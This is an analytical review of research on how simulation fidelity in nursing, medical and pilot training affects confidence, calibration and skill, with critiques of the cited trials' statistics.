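| Mean confidence | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Overconfidence score | −1.1 points | +6.6 points |
| Calibration score (median) | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Normalised resolution (median) | 0.198 | 0.192 |

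The more experienced nurses were more confident but no more accurate. The two groups' overconfidence scores differed by almost eight points (P = 0.01), several times the likely effect of moving from the booklet to the simulator. A hospital deciding how far to trust a nurse's stated confidence would therefore have learned more from her years of service than from the test format.

Yang and Thompson had already found the same pattern with written cases. For *Nurses' risk assessment judgements* (2010), they gave 25 cases to 103 students and 34 experienced nurses in 2007 and early 2008, before the simulator experiment. The students tended to be underconfident and the experienced nurses overconfident, and again the groups did not differ in accuracy. The pattern held across two rounds of data collection and two formats, which suggests that realistic presentation doesn't remove the extra confidence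 that comes with experience.

An average over both groups could still hide an effect on calibration. Suppose the simulator made everyone two points more overconfident. The students would go from about three points underconfident to one, making them better calibrated on average, while the experienced nurses would go from about five points overconfident to seven. The calibration score for the whole sample might hardly change. The researchers would need to compare the formats within each group, and with only 34 experienced nurses, a shift of that size would be hard to detect.

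Realism seemed to remove one advantage of experience. In *The effects of clinical experience on nurses' critical event risk assessment judgements*, Yang and Thompson examined how consistently each nurse applied her own way of combining the readings. Experienced nurses were more consistent than students on paper (P = 0.04) but not in the simulator, and they were no more accurate in either. Years of reading charts may help more with written figures than with a mannequin, but a single result at P = 0.04 is weak evidence for that.

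### Easy and difficult cases

In the simulator, the nurses were overconfident on difficult cases and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. Even perfectly calibrated nurses would have shown some of this pattern because of how the researchers defined difficulty.

The researchers used the Modified Early Warning Score, a checklist that scores each reading from 0 to 3. A total above five classified the patient as at risk. The 17 cases in which this classification matched what later happened to the patient counted as easy, and the eight in which it didn't counted as difficult.

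A nurse who followed the checklist every time and always stated 68% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if she got 17 of the 25 cases (68%) right. But if a researcher then used the patients' outcomes to divide the cases by difficulty, the nurse could be right on every easy case and wrong on every difficult one. She would look 32 points underconfident on the easy cases and 68 points overconfident on the difficult ones, even though nothing was wrong with her confidence, because she couldn't have known the outcomes used to sort the cases.

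The real nurses did not follow the checklist exactly, but they were right on almost 90% of the easy cases and only about 40% of the difficult ones, which is worse than guessing. Many of the difficult patients must have looked well and then deteriorated, or looked ill and recovered. Confidence also differed between easy and difficult cases, but less than accuracy did. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real failure to recognise hard cases, but the definition of difficulty makes it impossible to say how much.

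The results on time pressure have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues found that the 20-second limit increased confidence on easy cases and reduced it on difficult ones (P = 0.008). But the judgement counts in their later analysis show that 11 of the 12 timed cases were easy, so the effect on difficult cases comes from one patient, whom 38 of the 97 nurses judged correctly. Something unusual about that patient could have lowered the nurses' confidence just as easily as the time limit could.

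On the easy cases, the nurses were right 90% of the time with the time limit and 88% without it. So if the booklet had no time limits, time pressure probably doesn't explain much of the fall in accuracy. The evidence is imperfect because the timed and untimed cases involved different patients and the timed ones always came first.

### How the nurses used the readings

The simulator might have changed how well the nurses could judge their own answers if it had changed which readings they relied on. Yang and Thompson estimated how much weight each nurse gave to each reading from its correlation with her answers, scaling the weights to add up to 1. They estimated how much weight each reading deserved in the same way, from its correlation with the patients' actual outcomes.

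| Reading | Weight in actual outcomes | Median weight on paper | Median weight in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 0.320 | 0.275 | 0.280 |
| Level of consciousness | 0.301 | 0.245 | 0.236 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Temperature | 0.052 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

The nurses gave temperature about three times the weight it should have had and the other three readings in the table too little, whether they read the values in a booklet or saw and heard them at a bedside. The fifth reading, heart rate, had a weight of 0.248 in the outcomes, and on paper the nurses gave it slightly too much (0.265). In the simulator their weight for heart rate no longer differed significantly from the correct one, which Yang and Thompson describe as more appropriate use. But the medians for the other four readings suggest that heart rate's weight in the simulator was about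 0.26 or 0.27, so it probably hardly changed.

Judging by the medians, the nurses' strategies seem to have differed only slightly between paper and simulator, at least for the group as a whole. Yang and Thompson nevertheless conclude that nurses use markedly different strategies in more natural settings. There is better evidence that the nurses' judgements became less predictable in the simulator. A statistical model using all five readings accounted for 45% of the variation in their answers on paper and 39% in the simulator (pseudo-R²). This may be because the nurses differed more from one another in the simulator, or misread or misheard more of the signs.

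Yang and colleagues investigated why accuracy fell using the lens model, a method based on Brunswik's work that breaks a person's accuracy into parts. One part is how closely the person's way of combining the signs matches how the signs relate to outcomes. This match was 0.72 on paper and 0.69 in the simulator. Another part is consistency, and when the same patient appeared twice, the nurses' two answers agreed about equally well in both formats (correlations of 0.78 and 0.74, P = 0.12). Yang and colleagues tentatively concluded that the nurses had used the most important information less well in the simulator, and had not simply become less consistent.

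That explanation depends on a borderline result. The P value for the difference in matching was 0.033, 0.051 or 0.052, depending on the test, and Yang and colleagues treated the difference as real. In the main experiment, however, they treated a P value of 0.06 for overconfidence as showing no change. The two results are almost equally strong, so it would be more consistent to regard both as suggestive.

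Calibration may have changed so little partly because the nurses weighted the five readings in much the same way in both formats. The mannequin also showed none of the other signs they might notice on a real ward, such as pale skin, so the experiment couldn't show whether richer information would improve calibration or would inflate confidence as extra pages of biography did in Oskamp's study. The nurses were less confident with a groaning mannequin than with a booklet, which is some evidence that vividness alone doesn't make people more confident.

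### Other comparisons of the same kind

Few other researchers have compared formats while recording confidence in each answer. Most earlier studies of whether paper cases resemble real practice looked only at the judgements, and their results conflict. Yang and colleagues describe one in which nine British rheumatologists judged real patients and, some weeks later, written versions of the same cases; the two sets of judgements were significantly correlated. In another study, general practitioners' responses to written cases were unrelated to how often they referred real patients. Neither result shows whether the doctors knew when they were likely to be wrong.

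For *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung searched in February 2024 for studies that measured clinicians' confidence in a diagnosis. Of the 77 they found, 44 used written cases and only two used high-fidelity simulation. Calibration was analysed in 33. Another 20 had no measure of accuracy, often because they involved real patients for whom nobody had established the right answer. Aiyer and colleagues urge caution about applying results from written cases to everyday practice, citing the finding that nurses were less accurate and less confident in the simulator. That caution is sensible for levels of accuracy and confidence, but the York results give much less reason to think that written cases mislead about the gap between the two.

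Zolkin, Rüger and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of virtual reality on spatial–anatomical understanding in preoperative liver surgery*, compared two ways of viewing a model of a patient's liver. In their Berlin experiment, 58 medical students studied four models, two on an ordinary screen and two through a virtual-reality headset that let them walk around the organ. The researchers had added one tumour to each of the two simpler models and two to each of the others. After up to five minutes with a model and a one-minute break, the students answered questions about where the tumours were and rated how sure they were from one to five. Half began with the headset and half with the screen, which avoids the York experiment's problem with order.

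Here the more realistic format improved accuracy on the harder models but not on the simpler ones. The students scored 28.0 points with the headset and 26.4 with the screen (P = 0.002). Zolkin and colleagues studied confidence on the two kinds of question that had a plain right or wrong answer: which segment of the liver contained the tumour, and which path a critical blood vessel took. Average confidence was 3.30 with the headset and 3.21 with the screen, not a significant difference (P = 0.31).

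Confidence was equally informative about whether an answer was right in both formats. Zolkin and colleagues measured this with a statistic called gamma, which was 0.41 for each. A gamma of 0.41 means that when a right and a wrong answer have different confidence ratings, the right answer has the higher rating about 70% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.26 to 0.55 for the headset and from 0.27 to 0.55 for the screen, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

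The Berlin result agrees with the York one on resolution, even though added realism made one task easier and the other harder. It provides less evidence about overconfidence, because the students rated their confidence from one to five rather than as a probability. The confidence analysis was exploratory and combined the simple and complex models, although accuracy clearly improved only on the complex ones. Two surgeons worked out the reference answers in virtual reality, which could have favoured the headset if any answers were debatable.

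Unlike the York simulator, the headset gave the students depth cues that a flat screen lacks, so it changed the information they received as well as how it looked. The cues helped them with the harder models, but their confidence hardly changed. The effect on accuracy was modest in both experiments, so they can't show what happens to calibration when a realistic test is much harder than its plain version. The hard-easy effect would predict the largest rise in overconfidence in that case.

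## Randomised trials of realistic and simple mannequins in medical training

Hospitals buy lifelike mannequins mostly for training, so several research teams have randomly assigned trainees to practise on a realistic or a simple mannequin, then compared their performance and confidence. *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence* (Massoth, Röder and colleagues, 2019) describes one such trial, with 135 fourth-year medical students at the University of Münster. It concludes that realism inflated the students' confidence without improving their performance. That would mean realistic training makes people worse calibrated, but the trial measured something rather different from calibration.

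### The Münster trial

The students were learning advanced life support, the treatment of cardiac arrest with chest compressions, ventilation, drugs and a defibrillator. Sixty-seven trained in a simulated intensive care room on a mannequin that breathed, had pulses, turned blue and could talk. The other 68 trained in an ordinary ward room on a simpler resuscitation mannequin. Massoth and colleagues told the students that the study was a routine check of teaching quality, so they wouldn't know it concerned their confidence. After the training, the students worked in groups of four on a simulated case of ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct, and two investigators scored videos of their performance.

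Both groups learned about the same amount. On a 20-question test, the average score rose from 12 to 16.5 with the realistic mannequin and from 11.5 to 16 with the simple one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the final difference runs from 0.3 questions in favour of the simple mannequin to 1.3 in favour of the realistic one, so a large effect on knowledge is unlikely.

In the videos, the groups differed significantly on four of 25 measures, all in favour of the simple mannequin. Only 5% of its users failed to check the patient's breathing, compared with 20% of users of the realistic one. More of them assessed the heart rhythm (69% against 51%) and kept up chest compressions while preparing the defibrillator (42% against 21%). They also left more time between shocks (106 seconds against 91), closer to the two minutes that guidelines recommend.

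These four results are only weak evidence that training on the simple mannequin worked better. If the 25 measures were independent and the groups were equally skilled, four or more significant differences would occur about 3% of the time. But the measures came from the same few minutes of teamwork, so they were probably not independent. Some reported percentages are as low as 2%, which is impossible with only about 17 teams in each group, so the analysis seems to have counted each team's four members as separate cases. The tutors and the investigators who scored the videos also knew which mannequin each student had trained on.

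### What "overconfidence" meant

After the course, 41% of the realistic group thought they were better at handling a resuscitation than the students in the other group, whom they had never seen perform. Massoth and colleagues treat this as overconfidence. These students were comparing themselves with other people, whereas the nurses in the York experiment rated their confidence in each answer. The Münster researchers didn't ask the students how likely they were to carry out a particular step correctly, so the trial can't provide an overconfidence score or a calibration curve.

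The 41% of students in the realistic group who thought they were better than the simple group may have been right. If two groups are equally skilled, about half the students in each will be better than the typical student in the other. The students were mistaken only if they meant that their group as a whole was better. Showing that the mannequin caused this belief would also require knowing how many students in the simple group thought they were better than the realistic group.

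The planned main outcome would have been more informative. The students rated their own knowledge, skills and self-confidence on 10-point scales before and after the course, and Massoth and colleagues intended to compare the two groups' ratings. They report that students overrated themselves, but they give no group averages for these ratings. Their detailed results are about what the students believed about the two mannequins.

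| Belief | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic group: we have an advantage in learning | 69% | 53% |
| Simple group: we are at a disadvantage | 37% | 13% |
| Realistic group: realistic mannequins are better for learning | 84% | 88% |
| Simple group: realistic mannequins are better for learning | 69% | 38% |

Most of the realistic group believed they had an advantage before they touched the mannequin, so practising on it can't have created the belief. The share who believed this fell during the course, though the drop was not quite significant (P = 0.052). Massoth and colleagues suggest that realistic simulation is exciting and that positive emotions inflate people's view of their own performance, but in that case the share should have risen. Expectation fits the results better. The students assumed that expensive equipment teaches more, and they knew which group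 would use it.

Experience then corrected the belief mainly among those who used the simple mannequin. They found they could learn on it, and many stopped thinking they had missed out. The realistic group had no such experience because they never used the simple mannequin. *Residents' perceptions of simulation as a clinical learning approach* (Walsh, Garg and colleagues, 2017) also suggests that trainees' expectations can be hard to shift. In interviews, twelve junior doctors on an endoscopy course described simulation as a way for beginners to learn basic techniques, and their views were much the same before the course, just after it and four to six weeks later.

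The random assignment shows that being given the realistic mannequin left students with a higher opinion of such mannequins, but it can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of being told about it. A trial could separate them by training everyone on the same mannequin and telling only half of them that it was an advanced model. If that half became more confident, instructors could address the problem by telling trainees about the evidence on fidelity, without changing the equipment.

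### Simulation compared with other teaching

Massoth and colleagues saw their result as confirming an earlier trial from their department. That trial randomly assigned 33 fourth-year students to one session on an emergency method of inducing anaesthesia, taught through either simulation or group discussion of a case. Ten days later, 32 of them took an examination in a simulator. The simulation group rated themselves significantly higher, but their examination results were only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

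That trial was too small to show that the extra confidence was unjustified. The simulation group's advantage was about half a standard deviation, which would be a useful improvement if real, but with only 32 students the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 standard deviations worse to 1.2 better. The students may have been right to think they had learned more, at least about performing in a simulator.

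A larger trial at Okayama University Hospital had a similar result. In *Effects on postgraduate-year-I residents of simulation-based learning compared to traditional lecture-style education*, 76 new doctors received either simulation training or lectures from colleagues one year ahead of them. Knowledge improved by about the same amount in both groups, but the simulation group rated their own competence higher. A written test may miss practical skills, so their higher confidence could be justified here too. In another randomised comparison, *A Comparison of Simulation-Based Education and Problem-Based Learning in Pre-Clinical Medical Undergraduates*, the odds of answering a question correctly were more than three times as high after simulation as after problem-based learning.

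Training of any kind can make people feel more capable. In *Feasibility of scenario-based simulation training versus traditional workshops in continuing medical education*, Kerr, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) assigned 27 participants at a medical conference to a simulation or a conventional workshop. Both groups said afterwards that they were more comfortable assessing patients, although neither scored significantly better on a knowledge test. A rise in confidence after a realistic course is therefore evidence about realism only if a comparison group took a plainer course.

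### Does fidelity improve skill?

Whether extra confidence is excessive depends on how much extra skill the realistic mannequin provides. For a long time, it seemed to provide almost none. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies of listening to heart and lung sounds, surgical techniques and complex tasks such as resuscitation. Trainees improved with both realistic and simple simulators, and the average difference between the two was 1% to 2%.

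In *Learning Outcomes of High-fidelity versus Table-Top Simulation in Undergraduate Emergency Medicine Education*, Offenbacher, Petti and colleagues reached a similar result with teddy bears. Each of their 55 students in New York learned two topics with a teddy bear as the patient and two with the same advanced model of mannequin as in Münster. On a ten-point test, the students averaged 7.3 after the teddy bears and 7.0 after the mannequin. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.2 points in favour of the mannequin to 0.7 in favour of the bears, within the one-point limit for equivalence that the researchers had set in advance. The test covered only factual knowledge, and they did not measure confidence.

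Newer meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, have found some benefit from more realistic mannequins. *Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined 25 randomised trials, including the Münster one. *Educational efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in neonatal resuscitation training* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) and *Digital Health Professions Education in the Field of Pediatrics* covered training for emergencies in babies and children. The table gives the advantage of realistic over simple mannequins in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. An advantage of 0.36 means the average trainee taught with a realistic mannequin would outperform about 64% of those taught with a simple one.

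| Meta-analysis | Skill | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.57) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.35) |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.64 (0.06 to 1.21) | 0.39 (0.08 to 0.71) |
| *Digital Health Professions Education in the Field of Pediatrics* | 0.62 (0.17 to 1.06) | Not given |

The estimate of 0.64 for skill in resuscitating newborns is probably too high. It combines three trials, and Huang and colleagues list all three as finding no significant difference in skill (P = 0.13, 0.45 and 0.17). Even if all three favoured the realistic mannequin, their P values and sample sizes would imply an average advantage of about 0.3.

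Zeng and colleagues' figures also have problems. They report an advantage for realistic mannequins of 0.63 across all the trials that measured skill, but 0.36 in the comparison with simple mannequins and −0.08 in the comparison with traditional teaching. An overall average can't be higher than the averages of both its parts, so the separate figures must leave out some of the trials. Zeng and colleagues also include nine of the ten randomised trials in the earlier review, so the agreement between the two reviews is not independent confirmation.

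The older and newer reviews disagree less than they seem to. If trainees' scores on a skills test have a standard deviation of eight percentage points, an advantage of 0.36 standard deviations is about three points, not far from the 1% to 2% that Norman and colleagues found. A small benefit at the end of a course is plausible, but it is much less certain that the benefit lasts or helps patients. None of the trials that Zeng and colleagues reviewed measured performance in real resuscitations, and realistic training had no significant advantage in knowledge after three months or in skill after a year.

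Surgical simulators may be different, because trainees can repeat a delicate movement many times. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* (Li, Li and Yang, 2026) reviewed 30 randomised trials, most of them on keyhole surgery. Compared with traditional teaching, training on high-fidelity simulators, mainly virtual reality, shortened operating time by 0.68 standard deviations. Low-fidelity simulators, such as boxes in which trainees practise with real instruments, shortened it by 0.42. Surgical skill improved by 0.89 standard deviations with high-fidelity simulators and 0.71 with low-fidelity ones.

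The review gives a P value of 0.04 for the difference in operating time and 0.28 for the difference in skill. Recalculating from the published confidence intervals gives the same value for skill but about 0.16 for operating time, so the apparent advantage of high fidelity could easily be chance. The comparison is also indirect, since different trials tested the two kinds of simulator. Several trials on the review's list did not compare simulation with traditional teaching. In some, both groups used the same simulator and only one group received feedback from an instructor. The largest compared flat with three-dimensional displays.

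### When fidelity helps

Unlike box trainers, virtual-reality simulators usually measure the trainee's movements and report the results. Any advantage they have may come from this feedback and not from looking like a real operation. Hamstra and colleagues recommend that educators drop the word "fidelity" and focus more on how well the simulator's demands match those of the real task than on physical resemblance.

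A trial with 50 medical students suggests that functional realism might help trainees check a patient's condition. In *Utilizing High-fidelity Simulators in Improving Trainee Confidence and Competency in Code Management*, Tufts, Hensley and colleagues (2021) taught the students child resuscitation on a realistic or a traditional mannequin, then scored each student on 11 actions. Nearly everyone in both groups started chest compressions, gave oxygen and inserted a breathing tube, but the realistic group did better on four checks of the patient's condition.

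| Action | Realistic mannequin | Traditional mannequin |
|---|---|---|
| Checked airway | 100% | 52% |
| Checked breathing | 100% | 83% |
| Checked pulses | 96% | 48% |
| Checked capillary refill (how fast colour returns to pressed skin) | 78% | 22% |

Tufts and colleagues think that watching a mannequin stop breathing and turn blue teaches more than hearing an instructor announce it. This is plausible because students who find something when they check a pulse have a reason to keep checking. But each group took the test on the mannequin it had trained with. Students with the traditional mannequin may have skipped some checks because they expected to find nothing, but might have done them on a real child. The two groups were also taught and scored by different instructors. A fair comparison would test everyone on the same mannequin, or preferably on real patients.

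The effect of realism may also depend on experience. In Zeng and colleagues' review, realistic mannequins improved skill among junior doctors (by 0.55 standard deviations) but not clearly among students. One possible reason, given in *Simulation-based education in urology*, is that extra realism makes a simulation more complex, which can overload beginners who are still learning single steps. The evidence for a difference between the groups is limited, because the doctors and students took part in different trials and the interval for the doctors ran from 0.05 to 1.05.

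### Does confidence rise with skill?

If realistic training improves skill a little, a small rise in confidence would be appropriate. Both rose in the trial by Tufts and colleagues. Students rated themselves on 14 statements, and after training the realistic group was more confident on three: knowing the treatment algorithm, treating respiratory arrest and running a resuscitation. However, the researchers did not check whether the students who became more confident were the ones who performed better. They also acknowledge that students given the better equipment may have expected more from it and rated themselves higher as a result.

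In a Canadian trial, confidence rose more than measured skill. Memorial University's *Examination of the Effect of Low versus High-Fidelity Simulation on Neonatal Resuscitation* (2012) describes 66 medical students who learned to resuscitate newborns, 31 on realistic mannequins. The investigators predicted that realism would raise confidence and satisfaction but not performance, and the results largely matched this prediction. Students who trained on the realistic mannequins were more confident (P = 0.001). They also carried out slightly more steps correctly (95.2% against 91.3%), but the only step that differed significantly was drying the baby, removing wet towels and repositioning the head, which has little to do with how realistic the mannequin is.

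The extra confidence may have been reasonable, because seeing the result of an action is a good reason to feel surer of it. The extra confidence was greatest for skills where the mannequin responded by itself, for example when correct ventilation made the chest rise. Students with the simple mannequin had to rely on an instructor to tell them that the chest was rising. Both groups also did over 90% of the steps correctly, so a difference in skill would have been hard to detect.

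*Building capability* reports a similar comparison among 60 health professionals renewing their certificates in newborn resuscitation. Confidence rose after the simulation, but no more with the realistic mannequin than with the simple one. Skill and knowledge did not differ significantly either. Professionals who had resuscitated real babies may have been less impressed by the equipment than students were.

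| Trial | Trainees | Performance with the realistic mannequin | Confidence with the realistic mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massoth and colleagues | 135 students | Same knowledge, worse on 4 of 25 measures | 41% thought they outperformed the other group |
| Memorial University | 66 students | Better on one unrelated step | Higher |
| Tufts and colleagues | 50 students | Better on 4 of 11 actions | Higher on 3 of 14 statements |
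| *Building capability* | 60 professionals | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Combining trials does not settle whether realism affects confidence. Zeng and colleagues found almost no effect across five trials (0.03 standard deviations, interval −0.21 to 0.28). One of the five was the Memorial University trial. If its P value comes from an ordinary comparison of total scores, the realistic group's confidence was about 0.85 standard deviations higher. But Zeng and colleagues report that the five results varied no more than chance would produce, which would be impossible with one result so far from the average. In gynaecological surgery, Li and colleagues found that both kinds of simulator raised confidence by about the same amount compared with traditional teaching (0.73 and 0.68, P = 0.67).

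The answer can also depend on the questionnaire. *Knowledge, self-efficacy, satisfaction and self-confidence of nursing students for stoma care* compared students who had the same traditional teaching but practised with either low- or high-fidelity simulation. On a scale of self-confidence in learning, the high-fidelity group averaged 39.9 and the low-fidelity group 33.5. On a scale of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a task, the averages were 78.1 and 77.9 respectively. The study was not randomised. The high-fidelity group's self-confidence scores were also almost identical to one another, which suggests that nearly everyone in the group ticked the top answers, perhaps because they enjoyed the session.

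The Memorial University trial came closest to measuring calibration. Its students rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that they could do each of 20 tasks, and their instructors scored them on 16 steps of a resuscitation. But a rating of 50 meant "moderately can do", not an even chance of success. If the students had given the probability that they would do each of the 16 steps correctly, the investigators could have calculated an overconfidence score for each type of mannequin.

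## Trials of flight simulators and what pilots believed about their training

Airline pilots can now qualify on a new aircraft entirely in a simulator. Myers, Starr and colleagues, in *Simulator Fidelity, Training Transfer, and the Role of Instructors*, point out that a pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may therefore have paying passengers on board. Pilots' opinions strongly influence which simulators are considered good enough for this, and several trials have compared those opinions with how well pilots flew after training.

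### F-16 pilots and a touch-screen cockpit

*Is cockpit fidelity important for effective training?* (Estock, Stelzer and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with 43 US Air Force F-16 pilots, who had flown the aircraft for five years on average. More than half were instructors. It used two simulators, both running the real aircraft's software. One had the F-16's actual controls and displays and a 360-degree view. The other had a realistic stick and throttle and a 108-degree view, but its switches were pictures on a touch screen, so the pilots couldn't feel them move. The screen also couldn't show every panel at once.

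The pilots flew in teams of four, starting with three benchmark missions in the real-cockpit simulators. The researchers then randomly assigned two pilots from each team to the touch-screen simulators and two to the real-cockpit simulators for 17 training missions against enemy aircraft. Afterwards, all the pilots filled in a questionnaire about the training and flew three more benchmark missions in the real-cockpit simulators. The published averages are consistent with 24 pilots training on the touch screen and 19 in the real cockpit.

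Estock and colleagues expected the cockpit to matter most for turning flat sensor readings into a three-dimensional picture of the fight and for using the radar to find and track targets. A year earlier, in *Fidelity requirements for effective training*, Estock, Baughman and colleagues (2008) had examined keeping formation and fighting at close range, two skills that depend on the view outside. The two papers give identical statistics for the pilots and for enemy aircraft shot down, so they almost certainly describe the same experiment. The pilots rated from one to five how far they agreed that their simulator trained them effectively in each skill.

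| Skill | Touch screen | Real cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting sensors | 4.08 | 4.63 |
| Using the radar | 4.25 | 4.74 |
| Keeping formation | 1.67 | 3.26 |
| Fighting at close range | 1.83 | 3.37 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the two groups improved by similar amounts on nearly every performance measure. The next table shows the change from the first benchmark missions to the last on five of these measures. The minimum abort range is the distance at which a pilot should turn away from an enemy.

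| Measure | Touch screen | Real cockpit | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times an enemy came within minimum abort range | −63% | −44% | 0.19 |
| Time an enemy spent within that range | −74% | −61% | 0.46 |
| Enemy aircraft shot down | +5% | +10% | 0.73 |
| F-16s lost | −65% | −75% | 0.95 |
| Times out of position to support a teammate | +13% | −29% | 0.05 |

Estock and colleagues conclude that pilots' perceptions of a simulator can differ from its results. For sensors and radar, no measure of performance differed significantly between the two groups, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful difference. With 24 pilots in one group and 19 in the other, it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an advantage of 0.36 standard deviations, the advantage Zeng and colleagues estimated for realistic mannequins. The pilots also flew in mixed teams, so one pilot's success affected what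 was left for the others to do, and the statistical tests didn't account for this.

The measures were also erratic. The average distance between a pilot and his wingman fell by 41% in the touch-screen group and more than doubled in the other group, but even this difference was not significant (P = 0.36). Estock and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may have been too coarse to detect the effects of the cockpit. In interviews, pilots described extra steps the touch screen required, such as opening a data page to check their fuel because the screen had no fuel gauge.

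The pilots may have been right about formation flying. The touch-screen group got slightly worse at staying in position to support a teammate, while the real-cockpit group improved. The evidence for this difference is as strong as the evidence that pilots rated the touch screen worse for radar training, since both comparisons have a t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 2.07. It would be inconsistent to accept the difference in ratings as real and dismiss the difference in performance. However, the two papers report 12 measures of performance, and if these were independent, at least one would reach this level by chance almost half the time.

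Pilots who trained on the touch screen still gave it more than four out of five for sensors and radar, so they agreed that it had trained them effectively. They had flown the real-cockpit simulator in the first benchmark missions and knew what it offered, unlike the students in the Münster trial who used only the simple mannequin. Both groups of pilots rated their simulator much lower for formation flying and close-range fighting than for sensors and radar. Even the real cockpit scored only 3.26 for formation flying, so the pilots weren't simply giving high ratings for realism.

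The pilots flew the benchmarks in the real-cockpit simulators, which should have favoured those who had trained in them. It is therefore more striking that those pilots showed no clear advantage in sensor and radar skills. Their one advantage, in formation flying, is less convincing for the same reason. The experiment can't show which group would have flown better in an F-16.

### Simulator motion

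The most expensive dispute about fidelity in aviation is whether a simulator has to move. Most airline simulators stand on a platform with six extending legs, which tilts and shakes the cockpit. Zaal, Schroeder and Chung report in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator* that about 80% of the roughly 800 training devices qualified by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can move in all directions. They give three reasons: pilots accept moving simulators more readily, pilots prefer them, and regulators want simulators to be as lifelike as possible. An association of regional airlines has argued that motion adds 25% to the cost of renting a simulator and makes good training too expensive for smaller companies.

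The FAA and the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, ran four trials to test whether motion platforms were worth having. *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, 2011) reviews them. In the first three, one group of pilots trained with the motion on and another with it off, and then both groups flew with it on. This design is called quasi-transfer because the moving simulator stands in for the aircraft. Using a simulator let the researchers test engine failures and violent gusts that would be too dangerous to stage in flight.

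The second trial, with 40 Boeing 747 pilots, shows most clearly that motion affects testing and training differently. When an engine failed on take-off, pilots in the moving simulator pressed the rudder pedal sooner than those without motion, by 0.4 seconds in their first evaluation and 0.3 seconds during training. The difference disappeared once everyone had motion, because the pilots who had trained without it reacted faster as soon as they could feel the aircraft swing. Training without motion therefore did them no lasting harm, although a test without it would have made them look slower than they were.

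Some differences persisted after the switch, and not all favoured motion. On approaches with one engine out, the 747 pilots who had trained without motion kept closer to the line of the runway. In the third trial, with 49 pilots new to the Boeing 717, those trained with motion controlled their airspeed better. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues consider most of these differences too small to matter in operation. The trials also recorded nearly 80 measures, so about four would differ significantly by chance if each had a 5% risk of a false positive.

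A later trial by Zaal and colleagues found more effects. They trained 61 general aviation pilots with no motion, with one of two levels of ordinary platform motion, or with the full movement of a NASA simulator that travels about ten times as far as a typical training device. All the pilots then flew with the full movement. The training condition affected at least one measure in each of four tasks, including where pilots touched down and how many extra stall warnings they triggered while recovering from a stall. But some effects were the opposite of what was predicted, and some were only marginally significant. With about 15 pilots per group, the trial is better evidence that motion in training can affect performance than that more motion produces better pilots.

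### What pilots think when they can't tell

Researchers can hide whether a simulator's motion is on, which gives motion an advantage over mannequins and touch screens for studying belief. The simulator looks the same from inside either way, and moving scenery through the cockpit windows can create a convincing feeling of movement. In the Volpe trials, nobody told the pilots whether the motion was on or that the study was about motion. When the researchers invited free comments, very few pilots mentioned motion.

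Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants reported some physical motion 86% of the time when the simulator wasn't moving sideways or turning. In another, airline pilots reported motion more than 70% of the time when there was none. AVweb's *Simulator Training* recounts a 1976 experiment in which researchers randomly reversed the direction in which the cockpit banked. No participants noticed anything unusual, even when asked directly.

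Pilots therefore seem to prefer the equipment partly because they know about it. In a 1986 study that concealed the motion, pilots rated simulators as equally acceptable with and without it. Results from the Volpe trials were mostly similar, although the new 717 pilots rated the simulator higher during training if it was moving. The Münster trial made no such blind comparison, since its students always knew which mannequin they had been given. The F-16 pilots also knew which cockpit they were in, so their ratings could reflect both what they experienced and what they expected of a touch screen.

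Expectation does not fully explain the preference, though. In several helicopter experiments, pilots thought that motion made the simulation more faithful and reduced their workload, and it also improved their control. A helicopter is less stable than an airliner, so its pilot has more use for an early warning that it is starting to drift.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

In 2012 De Winter, Dodou and Mulder published a meta-analysis of simulator motion in training. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues report its main results from the in-press version, which combined 24 studies. The table gives the advantage of training with motion, in standard deviations.

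| Group of studies | Advantage of motion |
|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Ordinary manoeuvres in aeroplanes | 0.07 |
| Responding to disturbances in aeroplanes | 0.84 |
| Helicopter tasks | 0.86 |
| Final test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 |

The last two rows suggest that testing pilots in a simulator can give a misleading measure of what they have learned. Pilots who trained with motion had a very large advantage when the final test used the same motion, but in real aircraft their advantage was small and not statistically significant. The published paper, as quoted by AVweb, found "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft", but concluded that motion seemed important for beginners learning to handle disturbances or unstable vehicles.

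These comparisons are tentative because each row draws on different experiments. The experiments in real aircraft may have used other tasks or more experienced pilots, and some studies date from the 1960s, when simulators had far poorer visual displays. A small average effect in real aircraft also may not hold for airliners. Zaal and colleagues note that nobody has run a true transfer experiment with an airliner, in which pilots train with or without motion and then fly the real aircraft.

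In *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices*, written for the US Army, Stewart, Johnson and Howse (2008) cite a 2006 review which concluded that motion improves performance in the simulator, especially among experienced pilots, but found no evidence that the improvement carries over to the aircraft. They argue that the design of a training programme matters more than the fidelity of its equipment.

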